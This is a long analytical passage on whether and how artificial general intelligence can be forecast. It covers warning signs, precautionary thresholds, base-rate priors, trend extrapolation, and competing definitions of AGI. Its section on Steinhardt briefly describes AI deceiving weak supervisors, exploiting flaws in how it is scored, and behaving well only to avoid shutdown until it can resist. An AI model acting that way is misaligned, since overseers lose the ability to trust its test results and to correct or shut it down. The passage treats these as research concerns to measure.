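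Grace (2021), who leads AI Impacts, thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about how people respond to danger. In a televised rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. Grace thinks people usually escape danger because evidence builds up, they talk about it more, and a few of them risk embarrassment by speaking first. She accepts that being watched makes people less cautious, but she thinks this slows a society's response without stopping it, so the sensible course is to correct for the bias and make it easier to voice concern. In the months after the Statement on AI Risk, discussion grew quickly without any event that settled whether AGI was near, which fits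 Grace's description better than Yudkowsky's.

### When waiting is worth it

Even if late action costs more, it can still be sensible to wait. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion now or $30 billion later, and would fully prevent a disaster costing $500 billion. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If a clear warning is certain to come in time, waiting costs 0.10 × 30 = $3 billion on average, which is much cheaper than acting now. If the danger is real but the warning comes in time only with probability w, the average cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is

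0.10 × [30w + 500(1 − w)],

which is below 10 only if w is above about 85%. The argument for early action therefore depends less on the higher price of acting late than on how likely a usable warning is, which is why Yudkowsky's claim about alarms matters so much.

Some work also becomes easier with time. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer-science graduate could do in a week anything that neural-network researchers could do about five years earlier. He used this to argue that AGI might come sooner than people expected, but it is also a reason to leave some safety research until the tools improve. He answers that people who postpone work tend to keep postponing it. In MIRI's early days, supporters who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to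 land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. A planner with a real reason to wait should be able to say which tasks will start when, and Yudkowsky thinks most people who say "later" about AGI have no such schedule.

### Price's low bar

Price says that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals already work this way. Emergency departments treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts accept a greater risk of acquitting the guilty, because they regard convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake.

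His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets, had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold and had argued for hours against launching. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Requiring officials to have a number before they act would not have protected the crew, because management already had one and it was far too low.

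Price applies the principle to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering". He argues, without claiming that the risk is high, that there are leading scientists on both sides and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be certain enough to dismiss such a risk. In his view, the burden of proof is therefore much heavier for people who want to dismiss the danger than for those who want to investigate it.

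Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, which is compatible with Price's position. Price is mainly concerned with what deserves serious attention, and investigating a danger imposes far less on people than banning open AI models. A government could require little evidence to investigate a danger and much more to limit what people may do. Price's comparison with the courts supports this, because a restriction, like a conviction, is a serious harm to impose on people who have done nothing wrong.

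### Alien invasions and Pascal's wager

If the probability threshold for taking a risk seriously is low enough, every imaginable disaster deserves some of the government's time. Suppose the threshold is set in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. NASA's management considered a 1 in 100,000 risk of killing seven people acceptable. The equivalent for killing eight billion people is about 1 in 100 trillion, and nobody can show that an alien invasion is less likely than that. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions.

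Pascal's wager has the same problem. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* explains that many religions promise endless bliss to believers and endless punishment to everyone else, and that there could even be a god who punishes belief, so the wager is no help in choosing which religion to follow. Imaginary disasters give no clear guidance either. For example, broadcasting a message of peace into space might prevent an alien invasion or attract one.

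One reply is that people can decide which possible disasters to take seriously without estimating their probabilities. They can ask whether anyone has described how the disaster would happen, whether experts are worried about it, and how bad it would be. An alien invasion would be terrible, but few experts are worried about one, though that would change at once if astronomers saw Russell's spaceship. People described how a particle accelerator could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists examined the idea and found no danger. The risk from AI passes these tests because companies are openly trying to build AGI, researchers have described how people could lose control of it, and many leading scientists are worried.

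*Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that a list of worried experts is a poor substitute for evidence, because experts are subject to the same biases as everyone else. Price himself notes that expertise was much clearer in the *Challenger* case, where the engineers who gave the warning had designed the system that failed. Nobody has yet designed the AI that people fear. Expert concern is therefore a good enough basis for deciding what to investigate, but a weak one for imposing a costly rule.

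The filter also relies on a rough probability. A mechanism and a group of worried experts matter only because they make a disaster more likely than an invented one. From about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, Price calculates a risk of roughly 1 in 10 million per flight, which he offers as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He doesn't say what period the limit covers. A limit of 1 in 10 million per day would allow a risk of about 1 in 270 over a century, more than 36,000 times what the same limit per century would allow.

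However, deciding that a risk is above a very low threshold is much easier than estimating it. Someone may have no idea whether the risk from AI is 1% or 10% and still be confident that it is above 1 in 10,000. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people can reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in a billion they mostly confuse themselves. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude most invented disasters without requiring anyone to choose between 1% and 10%.

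Even this much may be too hard for people who are new to the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for odds instead of a percentage, their median answer fell from far above Price's limit to below it. The filter depends on the judgment of people who know the subject, and they need to say roughly where they have set the threshold so that others can challenge it.

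### Numbers that attract attention

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accuse forecasters of causing neglect by inventing numbers. They argue that surveys of AI scientists collect personal judgments, which writers then multiply by the number of people who might ever live. Rights and dignity count for less in such a calculation because they are harder to include. They say the result looks neutral but draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination by algorithms and the treatment of workers who train AI.

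Müller and Spielkamp also think that this kind of analysis favours dangers with short, simple causes. In one of their examples, human rights violations weaken democracy, countries then fail to cooperate, and humanity can't deal with threats to its existence. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as AI escaping human control, but say that people who study existential risk give it far less attention. They concede that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

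Müller and Spielkamp agree with the neglect argument that problems with numbers attached tend to push aside problems without them, but the two sides disagree about which problem is being neglected. An agency that leaves a risk blank and a forecaster who makes up 1% are both taking the second step Yankelovich warns about. But Müller and Spielkamp also report that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. If so, at least one wealthy institution was treating a poorly measured risk as substantial.

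That sum shows that concern about future AI attracted money, but it doesn't show that work on present harms lost any. Without that concern, some of the money might never have gone to work on AI. Present harms also aren't always harder to measure. A data centre's water use and the wages of the workers who train AI are easier to measure than the chance of extinction. The objection to multiplying a guess by an almost unlimited number of future people is much stronger. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the stakes, so the guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the conclusion. Price thinks the rivalry between the two causes is unnecessary, because good regulation of AI has to deal with both near and distant risks.

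### Measuring in order to see trouble early

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defends measurement as a way to prevent neglect. While working for Open Philanthropy, he wrote a call for research proposals on measuring and forecasting the risks of future AI, in which he observed that many researchers thought dangers such as deception by AI were speculative. He doubted that better arguments would persuade them. He expected them to be far more impressed by concrete examples of such behaviour and by evidence that it grows as models become more capable.

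One common worry is that people can't measure the gravest risks until it is too late. Steinhardt replies that they can often study a milder version first. For example, an AI system might learn to fool its human supervisors once it becomes more capable than they are. Researchers can look for this behaviour now by giving AI systems weak supervisors, such as hurried workers paid to check answers online. Measurement also includes experiments, not just extending trends. Experiments have found that some AI systems change suddenly during training, for instance by abruptly learning to exploit flaws in the way their success is scored. These results are a reason not to assume that a reassuring trend will continue.

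His example from finance is the 2008 crisis. By December 2005, unusually many borrowers were already behind on risky American mortgages issued only six months earlier. People who looked at those figures could have seen trouble more than two years ahead. But the crisis still happened, so an early measurement helps only if somebody is prepared to act on it.

Steinhardt argues for more measurement, which is different from refusing to act until measurement succeeds. One objection he considers is that an AI system might behave well only because it knows people would otherwise shut it off. Such a system could pass every test until it had the power to resist. Researchers can look for early forms of this behaviour, but if they find none, they may have used the wrong test. An official who follows a measurement requirement could easily read that result as proof that the system is safe.

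## Whether an unprecedented breakthrough can be forecast

If nobody could ever supply a reliable date for AGI, it would be unreasonable to demand one before preparing for it. Some critics think a reliable date is impossible because AGI would be a single invention. Forecasting works best on events that happen often, such as car accidents, or on quantities that change steadily, such as the price of solar panels. Nobody has invented AGI before, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often it happens or how long it takes.

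Every invention is unprecedented before someone makes it. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an online discussion, wrote that a lack of past experience is inherent to new technologies. Anyone who wants to learn from earlier technologies has to rely on shaky analogies, and can reach almost any conclusion by choosing which ones to look at. The objection therefore applies to forecasting any invention, and evidence from other inventions can help to test it.

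### Missing ideas and growing inputs

An invention may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, or on getting enough of some input, such as money, materials or computing power. The atomic bomb depended on both. In 1933, Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction but did not know of an element that could sustain one, and nobody could have said when physicists would find it. Once physicists knew that uranium nuclei split, building a bomb was largely a matter of obtaining enough uranium and engineers, so a forecaster in 1940 had much more relevant information than one in 1933.

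When an invention depends on an input, rapid growth in that input can make the invention's date easier to forecast. Suppose an invention needs between one and a thousand times as much computing power as people have today, and each doubling is equally likely to be the one that suffices. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If computing power doubles every year, the invention will arrive within about ten years, with a chance of about 10% in each. If it doubles every ten years, the same uncertainty is spread over about a century. This reasoning doesn't apply if the invention needs an idea that more computing power won't help anyone find.

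AI resembles both cases. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) uses the human brain to work out what would be enough for AI to match people at cognitive tasks. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. AI developers already had that much computing power, and for most tasks they had as much data as a person learns from, but they lacked an algorithm as good as the brain's.

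Better algorithms come from ideas, and ideas can accumulate. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) cites an OpenAI analysis in which better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given score on a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 over seven years. If AGI needs only more improvements of this kind, its arrival should depend mostly on growth in inputs. If it needs something that nobody has thought of yet, steady progress on tests could continue for decades without producing it. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI can be forecast is about which of these is true.

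### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy starts from a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Once a year, they learn how much effort researchers are putting in and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive soon.

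If 1/a is the chance that researchers would have succeeded in their first year, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is

P(next year) = 1 / (a + n).

This is the chance someone would give if they had seen a attempts before 1956, one of them successful, followed by n failures. Multiplying the chances of failure for each of the next k years gives

P(within k years) = k / (a + n + k − 1).

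With a = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession. After 64 years of failure, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because a = 2 implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. He prefers values of a between 100 and 1,000. His best guess, 300, lowers the chance by 2036 to about 4%.

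There have now been 70 years of failure. The table shows how much the answer still depends on a. It also shows the probability that such a long failure would have seemed to have in 1956, which is (a − 1)/(a + 69).

| First-year chance | Chance in 1956 of 70 years without AGI | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 59% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 81% | 2.6% |
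| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 0.9% |

Two people who agree about everything that has happened since 1956 can therefore put the chance of AGI within ten years at 12.3% and 2.6%, because one started from an assumption of 1 in 2 and the other from 1 in 300. Seventy years without AGI are good evidence that it was never going to be easy, since that outcome was about 57 times as likely on the second assumption as on the first. But they can't show whether AGI is hard or extremely hard. The same outcome was only 1.6 times as likely on an assumption of 1 in 1,000 as on 1 in 100, and those two assumptions give ten-year chances that differ by a factor of six.

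Davidson chose his range by comparing AGI with other developments, and he calls all the comparisons fairly weak. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields have achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and then adjusts for having picked only successes. A well-known open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He also argues that a technology this disruptive should be at least as rare as earlier transformations of work and society. He counts two of these in history, which suggests that the first-year chance of AGI is below 1 in 130.

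A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of Davidson's method, called the method useless, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" or to give one a probability. Davidson admits that research isn't a series of independent attempts, but argues that his results depend on the numbers he puts in and not on this simplification. When he required several separate breakthroughs instead of one, while keeping the same chance of success within the first hundred years, the 4% rose to between 5% and 7%. This defends the form of the model fairly well, but not the choice of *a*, which remains a judgment.

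### Effort and progress that a count of years leaves out

Counting each year as one attempt gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when many did. Davidson therefore also tries counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as one attempt. He assumes that this total grows by 11% a year, against 4.3% for the number of researchers in the United States as a whole, so AI gets about two and a half times as many attempts each year as a typical field would. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system raises it to about 15%. His overall estimate, which also gives some weight to AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

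Even these versions leave out how good AI has become. In Davidson's version with a = 300, the chance of AGI in the coming year was 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure and is 1 in 370 after 70. It fell slightly over six years in which AI improved enormously, because the method counts only whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson lists this as a weakness of the method. In 2021, he thought it made the figures for the next few years too high, since the best AI was nowhere near AGI, but it may now make them too low.

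### Steady trends and sudden jumps

If researchers can measure progress, they can try to extend the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well this works for technology costs. They collected cost records for 66 products, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Starting from past dates, they estimated each product's trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast its cost up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

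Their model assumes that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and that costs do not return to the old trend after a shock. If K is the typical size of a shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used, then

Expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks adding up, and the τ²/m term comes from estimating the trend from only m past changes. With m = 5, the part in brackets is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for 20 years ahead, so the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years. The actual squared errors were roughly twice what this simple version predicts, because a shock in one year tended to continue into the next. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model predicted the size of the errors well over the whole 20 years.

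Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how wide a range can be when it reflects the real uncertainty. In 2013, panels cost $0.82 per watt and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Extending the trend gives about $0.15 for 2030, but the model's 95% range runs from about $0.02 to a little over $1. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. An energy ministry could use such a forecast, although it leaves the exact price very uncertain.

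The study supports forecasting a trend in AI, such as the cost of computing power, more than it supports forecasting AGI. This method could not have predicted the first solar panel, since there were no earlier prices to extend. The researchers also included only technologies that were improving, and in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. Using another kind of trend may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product people had made. The two usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either was right.

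Trends can also break, and Farmer and Lafond found some clear breaks in their records, though not enough to make forecasting hopeless. AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, deliberately searched for breaks. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, to some measure of technology. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, which sped up short messages across the ocean by about as much as 2,000 years of earlier progress would have.

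AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, and a jump equal to a century or more in 15. These shares probably exaggerate how common jumps are, because the group chose technologies that seemed likely to have had them. Farmer and Lafond's collection has roughly the opposite bias, because it includes only products with regular cost records. Neither study gives the chance of a jump in AI over the next ten years.

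It is also easier to jump a century ahead of a slow trend than a fast one. If a technology improves by 0.5% a year, a sudden gain of 65% equals a hundred years of progress. If it doubles every year, a hundred years of progress multiplies it by about 10³⁰. The computing power used to develop AI has grown quickly, so it is hard to imagine a jump of a century there, but not a jump of several years. Steady progress can still surprise people, because it may continue for years while almost nobody outside the field is watching.

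### Fission and flight

People who argue that breakthroughs arrive without warning often tell the same few stories. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech, was irritated by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, by some accounts the next morning. Ord and Yudkowsky both cite this story, Fermi's remark that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and Wilbur Wright's remark that flight was fifty years away to warn against trusting experts who say that something is impossible or far off.

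Each story is less clear than it first appears. Rutherford's speech helped provoke the discovery that proved him wrong, so the timing was not pure coincidence. Ord also acknowledges that the idea may have come to Szilard later, and that Rutherford may have been hiding his real opinion. Fermi's 10% may have been a reasonable estimate. Wright made his remark in private, and it is known only because he recalled it in 1908, after he had succeeded. It may have reflected a moment of discouragement more than a considered forecast.

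A bigger problem is how people found these examples. Someone who searched thousands of expert forecasts for embarrassing mistakes could collect a handful whether experts were right 99% of the time or nearly always wrong. An engineer who correctly said in 1900 that some machine was fifty years away is unlikely to have become an anecdote. The stories are therefore weak evidence of how often experts are wrong.

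Even selected examples can set a lower limit on how often breakthroughs surprise experts. If nuclear weapons and aeroplanes both belong among the hundred most important inventions, then at least 2% of those inventions surprised some leading experts. An invention can therefore arrive early even when an expert has confidently said it is fifty years away. But Szilard and his colleagues, like scientists in several countries, took the possibility of a nuclear bomb seriously years before the first was built, so the surprise was far from universal. Much of the public's surprise in 1945 was due to wartime secrecy. AI research has been more open than wartime nuclear research, but the leading companies could still keep an important advance secret.

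### Extrapolating from what AI can do now

Erdil argues that people who forecast AI by extending its current abilities have repeatedly underestimated its progress. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could take over only tasks for which programmers could write suitable rules. AI systems then learned to do many tasks without anyone understanding their internal calculations. Later in the decade, many economists described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, until systems appeared that could write and draw. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

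Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. He started from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automating 23% of those would be worthwhile. That leaves 4.6% of tasks, and he assumed their costs would fall by about 15%. Erdil considers this a fair estimate for slightly better versions of the AI of 2024, but he expects AI to learn many tasks that it could not do at all then.

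Erdil still recommends extending trends for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For other tasks, he estimates how much computation people would need to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. His lower limit is the amount they had already used, between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations. His upper limit is 10⁴⁵, the largest amount of useful computation that he thinks evolution could have done. He treats every tenfold increase in this range as equally likely to be enough. If the total grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, it covers three of at least 15 tenfold increases, which gives a chance of about 20%. He halves this because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because more computing power can make up for a worse algorithm.

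The limits are uncertain, but the result doesn't depend strongly on them. Davidson cites an estimate of 10⁴¹ operations for evolution instead of 10⁴⁵. Combining either figure with either end of Erdil's lower limit gives between 16% and 27% before halving. The more important assumption is that spending more on computing power will lead to the missing algorithm, and someone waiting for an unknown idea would deny that.

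Erdil's examples have the same weakness as the stories about Rutherford and Wright, because he chose them to make a point and all of them are underestimates of AI. Some, such as Ng's description of the AI of 2016, were not dated forecasts, and the ten years covered by Acemoglu's forecast are not over. Erdil contrasts them with Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in 2029, but that date has not arrived either. The examples are good evidence that AI's present limits are a poor guide to its limits in ten years, but they don't show that estimates based on the brain's computing power give the right date.

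### How much wider a forecast should be

AGI's lack of precedent is a good reason for a wide forecast. Davidson's work suggests that someone who knew only the history of technology and the effort put into AI could reasonably have put the probability of AGI by 2036 anywhere from 1% to 18%. A range that wide often can't settle a decision. For example, the ten-year figures of 2.6% and 12.3% fall on either side of the 5% threshold for the ministry's $50 million programme.

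But such a range still rules out very low forecasts. To give AGI only a 1 in 10,000 chance over the next ten years on the basis of failure so far, someone would have needed to start in 1956 with a first-year chance of about 1 in 100,000. They would have thought researchers needed about 100,000 years for an even chance of success. Such pessimism seems hard to justify, since many scientists considered the goal achievable.

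Very high probabilities need other evidence too. Even Laplace's rule, which starts from a very optimistic assumption, now gives AGI only about a 12% chance of arriving in the next ten years. The highest figure in Davidson's main comparison was 28% by 2036, which he reached by counting growth in computing power and ignoring most of the early failures. Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 is for the automated coder, a different and probably easier milestone, but a forecast that early has to rest almost entirely on what AI systems have recently learned to do and how fast they are improving. A reader who finds that evidence unconvincing would be left with something like Davidson's range. Giving AGI no chance would require a separate argument that it is impossible.

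## Whether general AI is an event with a date

Davidson's range of 1% to 18% depends on his demanding definition of AGI. With a looser definition, the same history could support higher figures. Without a definition, a forecast could be neither right nor wrong, because nobody could tell whether the event had happened.

### Six definitions

Most published forecasts define their milestone, but the definitions differ so much that an AI system could meet one of them years before another. Metaculus has two popular questions, about "weakly general" and "general" AI. The easier, "weakly general" question requires a single system that can do several things a typical college-educated person would find easy, including passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both (Metaculus, 2023). Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the harder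 question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which specifies a two-hour Turing test with images and audio as well as text. Alexander summarises the other tests in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table compares these two milestones with four others.

| Milestone | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes the SAT, interprets ambiguous sentences, plays video games and passes a Turing test |
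| General AI (Manifold's copy) | One system answers expert questions on any subject, passes programming interviews, assembles a Lego set and passes the two-hour Turing test |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A system on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the human cost |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
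| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI |

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that people often confuse. The first is capability, when a system with a given ability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the ability becomes part of widely used products. The third is social transformation, when AI measurably changes things like productivity, jobs or national security.

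All six milestones in the table are mainly about capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's comes closest to requiring deployment, because the system has to be on sale, but nobody has to be using it. For "full automation of labor", AI Impacts asks only when the machines *could* be built, so the milestone could be reached while everyone still had a job. Sarma and colleagues, however, describe it as requiring deployment.

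The stages may be far apart. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, though trying a chatbot is easier than reorganising a factory. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

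Even a careful organisation can use two definitions of AGI at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its panel's answers uses the definition in the table, but a footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's definition is stricter because it compares AI with the best humans, but looser because it sets no limit on cost and doesn't require AI to cover every occupation.

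### Wording and dates

The AI Impacts survey gives the clearest evidence of how much a question's wording affects the answers, because its organisers have asked about both tasks and occupations in every round. Alexander reports the medians from 2016, Sarma and colleagues report those from 2022 and 2023, and Portfolio reports those from the latest round.

| Time of answers | Machines can do every task | Every occupation can be automated | Gap |
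|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Logically, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but in all four rounds it was more than half a century later. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for occupations also moved 26 years further into the future, while the date for tasks hardly changed.

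The occupation question came at the end of a list of questions about particular jobs, which may have led respondents to think of the jobs that are hardest to automate. Alexander's broader explanation is that many of the AI researchers may have had no firm opinion. They had spent their careers on problems such as computer vision or robot arms, and may never have thought about when machines would match people at everything. In a 2010 poll, more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals", presumably because people without a firm opinion formed one as they answered.

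This makes it hard to take 2047 or 2116 as the profession's considered view. The evidence that opinion has changed is less affected, because a quirk of wording repeated in each round can't easily explain why both dates have moved earlier since 2022.

Forecast dates also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2016, AI Impacts asked in which year AI would have a 50% chance of reaching an image-recognition milestone, and the median answer was 2020. When it asked for the chance of reaching the same milestone by 2026, the median answer was also 50%. Anyone who gave a 50% chance by 2020 should have given a higher chance by 2026, unless they thought the extra six years would make no difference.

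Sarma and colleagues report that differences in framing can move a date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A hypothetical respondent, Eva, shows how this can happen. Asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence becomes as likely as not, she says 2045. Asked instead for the chance that it will arrive by certain years, she says 40% by 2046 and 65% by 2076. Linear interpolation puts the median implied by her second set of answers at

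2046 + 30 × (50 − 40) / (65 − 40) = 2058,

which is 13 years later than the date she gave directly. One plausible reason is that a request for a year invites her to assume that the milestone will become likely at some point, and leaves her only to choose when. A request for a probability lets her express doubt by giving a low number.

Forecasters may also pay too little attention to how a question defines general AI. Alexander found that forecasts for the two Metaculus questions had moved more or less together, although the tests are quite different. He takes this to mean that forecasters were responding to AI progress in general. This isn't proof that they ignored the details, because the same advances could have brought AI closer to passing both sets of tests. But if they did ignore them, the published date is partly a forecast of whatever they imagine "general AI" to be.

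### Milestones that people can settle

The easiest milestones to settle are tests with a score, but an AI system may pass a test without much else changing. One example is the exam-based Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which Narayanan and Kapoor thought almost useless for policy.

A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. On September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Both statements can be true, because solving puzzles is only part of what people mean by general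 intelligence. The score also depended on the software, so a forecast that AI would exceed 90% by the end of 2026 would have come true with OpenAI's features but not yet with the standard software.

One way to make a test more meaningful is to require more of it, but a system then has to pass the hardest part before the milestone counts as reached. If T₁ to Tₙ are the dates on which AI meets each requirement, the date for the whole is

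T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Suppose a milestone has five requirements and AI has a 90% chance of meeting each by 2035. If the requirements are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the same advance would satisfy all of them, the chance is 90%. So forecasters who agree on the chance of meeting each requirement can still disagree on the chance of reaching the milestone.

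A demanding definition can also put the date after most of the change has happened. An AI system that had transformed science and office work would fail the harder Metaculus question if it couldn't assemble a Lego set. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition would give a date of 2045 if AI outperformed professionals in 95% of office occupations by 2032 but not in the rest until 2045. That date would be of little use to people who lost their jobs in 2033.

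Someone also has to carry out the tests. Alexander quotes a highly ranked Metaculus forecaster who worried less about whether an AI could pass them all than about whether any AI would take them. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* therefore also accepts a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could pass. This is practical, but it gives companies with a product to sell some influence over the date. In a dispute, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote. They use the date when the public first learned of the system, so a vote in 2030 could place the arrival of weakly general AI in 2028.

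Other forecasts rely on judges from the start. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a vote of its panel, and one XPT question asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement among "industry experts". One user who was interested in betting rejected this condition, saying that industry experts are biased.

A forecast of a verdict combines two kinds of uncertainty, about what AI will be able to do and about what the judges will mean by AGI:

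P(judges say yes) = Σ P(judges use definition d) × P(AI meets definition d).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the judges will use a loose definition, which AI has a 90% chance of meeting by 2030. There is a 50% chance that they will use a moderate one, which AI has a 20% chance of meeting, and a 20% chance that they will use a strict one, which it has a 2% chance of meeting. The overall probability is 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.004, or about 37%. Almost three-quarters of that comes from the loose definition. If experts began to use the word "AGI" more freely, the forecast would rise even if nobody expected anything different of the technology.

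### "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report (2026) promises that each of its yearly predictions will have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". Most of the nine in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) come reasonably close. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. But the last is just "AGI 2027", the prediction that Lee criticised for having no definition.

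The report's record shows why a threshold is useful. A year earlier, it predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that spending on advertising by such agents would reach $5 billion. Neither happened, so the report graded the prediction a miss. Lee calls it the most useful of that year's predictions, because readers learned that people had begun shopping through AI agents but only on a small scale. By contrast, the report gave partial credit to a 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to "dominate the discussion", and said it wasn't clear how to evaluate it.

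Lee considers two defences of "AGI 2027". The first is that the prediction may be more a flourish for the report's tenth year than a serious forecast. The second is that leaving AGI undefined may be honest, since nobody agrees on a definition and the choice largely determines the answer. The second defence describes the problem correctly, but forecasters can deal with it by choosing a definition and admitting that others would choose differently. The omission is hard to fix later because the report's rules forbid editing published predictions.

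Benaich (2026) notes in *The State of AI Report 2026* that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement in AI, which is at least one fact that a definition could have used. Another of the nine predictions is that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models given equal time and computing power. This prediction is much more informative than "AGI 2027", though Lee points out that someone would still have to decide what counts as beating the humans.

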